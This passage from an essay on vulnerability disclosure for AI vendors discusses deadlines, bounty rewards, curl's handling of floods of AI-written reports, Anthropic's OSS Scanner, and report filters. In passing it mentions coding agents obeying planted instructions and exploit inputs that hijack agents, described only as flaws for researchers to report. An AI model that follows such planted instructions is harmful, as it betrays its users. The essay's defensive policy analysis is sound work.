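| "If we miss that deadline, you may ask a coordinator to step in." | The vendor has broken its promise, and she knows what she may do next |

The third version is a commitment in the ordinary sense, though she would probably have trouble enforcing it in court. It also specifies that a person will reply, because an automatic email would satisfy a promise to "respond". A full policy needs separate deadlines for a first reply, a decision and payment. A vendor can be less confident in promising a date for a fix, because a fix may require retraining a model.

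A team can respond quickly even if its disclosure policy is vague about timing. Under its policy, curl acknowledges each report but sets no deadline, and it releases fixes "as soon as possible". Yet Stenberg (2025) reported in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the team's first response came within an hour on average.

A firm deadline can also fail. Because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, the CVE program's rules require it to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. When its volunteers planned to take July 2026 off from all vulnerability reports, Stenberg was told that they couldn't ignore the critical ones. He replied that they could, and that another body could assign any numbers urgently needed. He writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that nobody needed one that month.

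A vendor that receives a surge of reports can miss any deadline it set when fewer were arriving. If ten reports arrive each day and the staff can assess eight, 40 will be waiting after 20 days, and a new report will wait five days to be assessed. The wait will grow by a quarter of a day every day. The vendor could still keep a promise to acknowledge reports within two days, but should allow itself more time to decide on them.

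### Whether higher rewards bring better reports

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) cites earlier research on bounty platforms, which found that organizations with higher rewards received more reports. Many organizations still received fewer reports over time. Like the comparisons of program rules, the correlation between rewards and reports doesn't establish cause.

Google's July 2024 reward increase provides better evidence, including some on quality. Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities by dividing the percentage change in the number of bugs by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid.

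| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Change in number | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5, 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The number of exceptional reports more than tripled, though from a low base. Google's reviewers decide which reports are exceptional, so a change in how they judge reports could explain part of the increase. The estimate for bugs in the most sensitive systems was even higher, at 7.24, but very imprecise, with an interval of 2.20 to 32.44.

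After the reward increase, existing participants shifted toward the most valuable bugs. The number of first-time reporters stayed about the same each month, but they included a small group who found unusually many bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that two kinds of people report to Google. Professionals go where the pay is best, while incidental researchers, the majority, find a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. If so, raising the maximum reward does little to encourage a report from a programmer who notices her coding agent obeying a planted instruction, and a guaranteed minimum would probably do more.

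In some scenarios in the economic model of *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a firm should lower its reward as more cooperative hackers take part. AI tools might also make a lower reward the better choice if they let many more people search for bugs.

### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

The Google data end in 2024, before AI tools made reports easy to produce. This matters because the effort of writing a report used to discourage people with weak findings, and without that obstacle a bounty rewards quantity. Under the earlier model of the decision to report, a report with a 3% chance of earning $1,220 is worth about $37 on average, so nobody would spend $500 worth of time on it. Someone who can have a chatbot write it for $5 comes out $32 ahead on average, and can send fifty such reports.

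Better AI tools create a different problem by finding more real flaws than people can handle. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. Most have no direct connection to Anthropic's search for bugs in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

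Anthropic's public ledger shows how far fixes can lag behind discoveries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 entries as of November 2:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

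By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard puts the share at about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can't count what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Even at the higher rate, thousands of known flaws have no known fix.

The need for human review also holds up reports before they are sent. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves, which moves much of that work to them.

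### What curl changed in 2026

Curl has documented its response to this flood more fully than any other project. Its bounty began in 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Over 15% of reports used to be valid, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. One report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that did not exist and included faked output from a debugging tool as evidence.

The curl team tried milder measures first, according to Brockmeier. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and curl ended the bounty at the end of that month. Stenberg said the team wanted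 to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies". He rejected an entry fee because it would involve refunds and international payments and would exclude some honest reporters.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | curl ends its bounty and leaves HackerOne for GitHub | Fewer reports in the first two weeks, with some worthless ones among them |
| March 1 | It returns to HackerOne without rewards | About twice as many reports as in 2025, with 15% to 16% confirmed |
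| July | It accepts no reports for a month | Seven reports in the first week of August, one of them confirmed |
| October 26 | It moves reports of low and medium severity into public view | More than 50 public reports by mid-November |

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that ending payment improved the quality of reports. The number of reports rose, whereas it should have fallen if money had been the main attraction. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of April 11 that more than twenty other projects had told him they had seen the same trend. Posting as bagder, he answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked what curl had done to get better reports.

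Money may still have contributed to the earlier flood of bad reports, as Stenberg suspected. But HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, and a member of Stenberg's audience described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid. The evidence shows only that curl still receives plenty of valid reports without paying for them. A small AI vendor might not, since curl is famous and credit for finding a flaw in it looks good on a résumé.

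The October change was a response to the volume of reports, about ten a day according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he explains that public reports let outsiders help assess flaws and check fixes. He concedes that attackers also get slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The team therefore keeps high and critical flaws private, but these make up less than a tenth of submissions.

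In November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the change recommended in the remaining report would have created the problem it was meant to prevent. So 41 of the 45 reports described real flaws, but most of those flaws were less serious than reported. Requiring proof wouldn't have stopped these reports, many of which included working demonstrations. The team instead raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so its severity scale now also limits its workload.

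### What each rule stops

| Rule | Poor reports it stops | Good reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Declare any use of AI | Very few, since careless reporters can lie | Those from honest people who fear that a "yes" will count against them |
| Prove that the flaw works | Invented flaws, if staff run the proof themselves | Those from people who can see a flaw but can't build an attack |
| Limit each person's open reports | Reports sent in bulk | Some from very productive researchers |
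| Ban people who send bad reports | Those from people who value their account | Later reports from people who made one honest mistake |
| End payment | Those from people who only want money | Those from professionals who need it |

A complete ban on AI would exclude too many useful reports. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of November 14, Anthropic found a high-severity vulnerability in curl in 2026, and the project joined OSS Scanner as a result. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools and found five vulnerabilities in curl, argues that AI lowered the quality of the typical report while improving the best ones. AISLE has an interest in that conclusion, but Stenberg also writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports are now usually accurate, "even if much too wordy".

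Requiring proof is the most promising rule against poor reports of AI flaws, because a vendor can often check the proof automatically. If a researcher submits the exact input that hijacks an agent, software can run it in twenty fresh sessions before anyone reads the report. This wouldn't work for every flaw. For example, bias in a hiring assistant may show up only across hundreds of résumés.

Such a filter would be worthwhile, for example, if a vendor's staff could assess only 100 reports a month and couldn't tell good reports from bad without assessing them. Any reports beyond those 100 would join a backlog that never clears.

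| | Reports a month | Valid reports | Bad reports removed | Valid reports removed | Valid flaws found without filter | Valid flaws found with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, careful filter | 200 | 20 | 80% | 10% | 10 | 18 |
| Flood, harsh filter | 200 | 20 | 80% | 60% | 10 | 8 |
| No flood, careful filter | 80 | 20 | 80% | 10% | 20 | 18 |

In the first case, the filter discards two valid reports but lets the staff reach eight more than before. In the second, it loses more valid reports than the backlog did. In the third, the staff could have read every report, so the filter saves them 50 assessments but loses two flaws. At four hours per assessment, that saves 100 hours of work for each lost flaw, which may not be worth it if one of the flaws leaks users' keys.

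More generally, if the staff can assess a share *k* of all reports, and a filter that removes a share *g* of the valid ones brings the rest within their capacity, the vendor finds more flaws with the filter when

*g < 1 − k*

A vendor should therefore review its filter whenever it hires more staff or receives fewer reports. It also needs an estimate of *g*, which it could get by assessing a random sample of rejected reports. That sample would not include reports that people never wrote after reading the rule.

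### Harsh wording and newcomers

In early 2026, curl's disclosure page warned people who wasted the team's time on "crap reports" that "we will ban you and ridicule you in public" (*curl Removes Bug Bounties*). The current policy asks reporters to write briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. Both texts discourage careless reports, but the current one also gives newcomers guidance on what to do.

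Threats probably deter newcomers more than careless reporters. A threat works on people who suspect it applies to them. Stenberg told his audience that many people believe a chatbot's claim to have found a security problem, so they have no reason to think their report is bad. Someone who sends reports in bulk from a throwaway account has little reputation to lose, but a student reporting her first flaw under her own name may be unsure whether it counts, and public ridicule could follow her for years. She may also have used a chatbot to improve her English, and Stenberg lists perfect English among the signs of an AI-written report.

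There is no direct evidence on this question. The closest comparison is the study of Chinese hacking forums, where newcomers cut back more than veterans after a new law, but a criminal statute is much more frightening than a harshly worded web page. Curl's experience doesn't settle the question either. Its threat did not stop the flood of poor reports, but the project can't count the people who read it and decided not to report.

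A rule that removes few valid reports overall can still remove a large share of those from newcomers. The careful filter in the example above removed 10% of valid reports, or two out of 20. If five of the 20 came from first-time reporters, both removed reports could have been among those five. This would be a serious loss for an AI vendor, which depends more on first-time reporters.

A limit on open reports probably treats newcomers best, because someone with a single flaw will never notice it. In October, curl adopted such a limit for proposed code changes, allowing each contributor two at a time. An AI vendor could combine a limit with a plain request for proof:

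"You may have up to two reports open at once until we accept one. You may use AI, but run the attack yourself and send us the exact input. If we can't reproduce it, we will tell you why and close the report without penalty. We ban people only for inventing evidence or repeatedly ignoring these rules."

A field trial like the one described earlier for HackerOne could test whether this wording keeps more newcomers than a threat does. The trial would count the valid flaws that first-time reporters submit under each wording.
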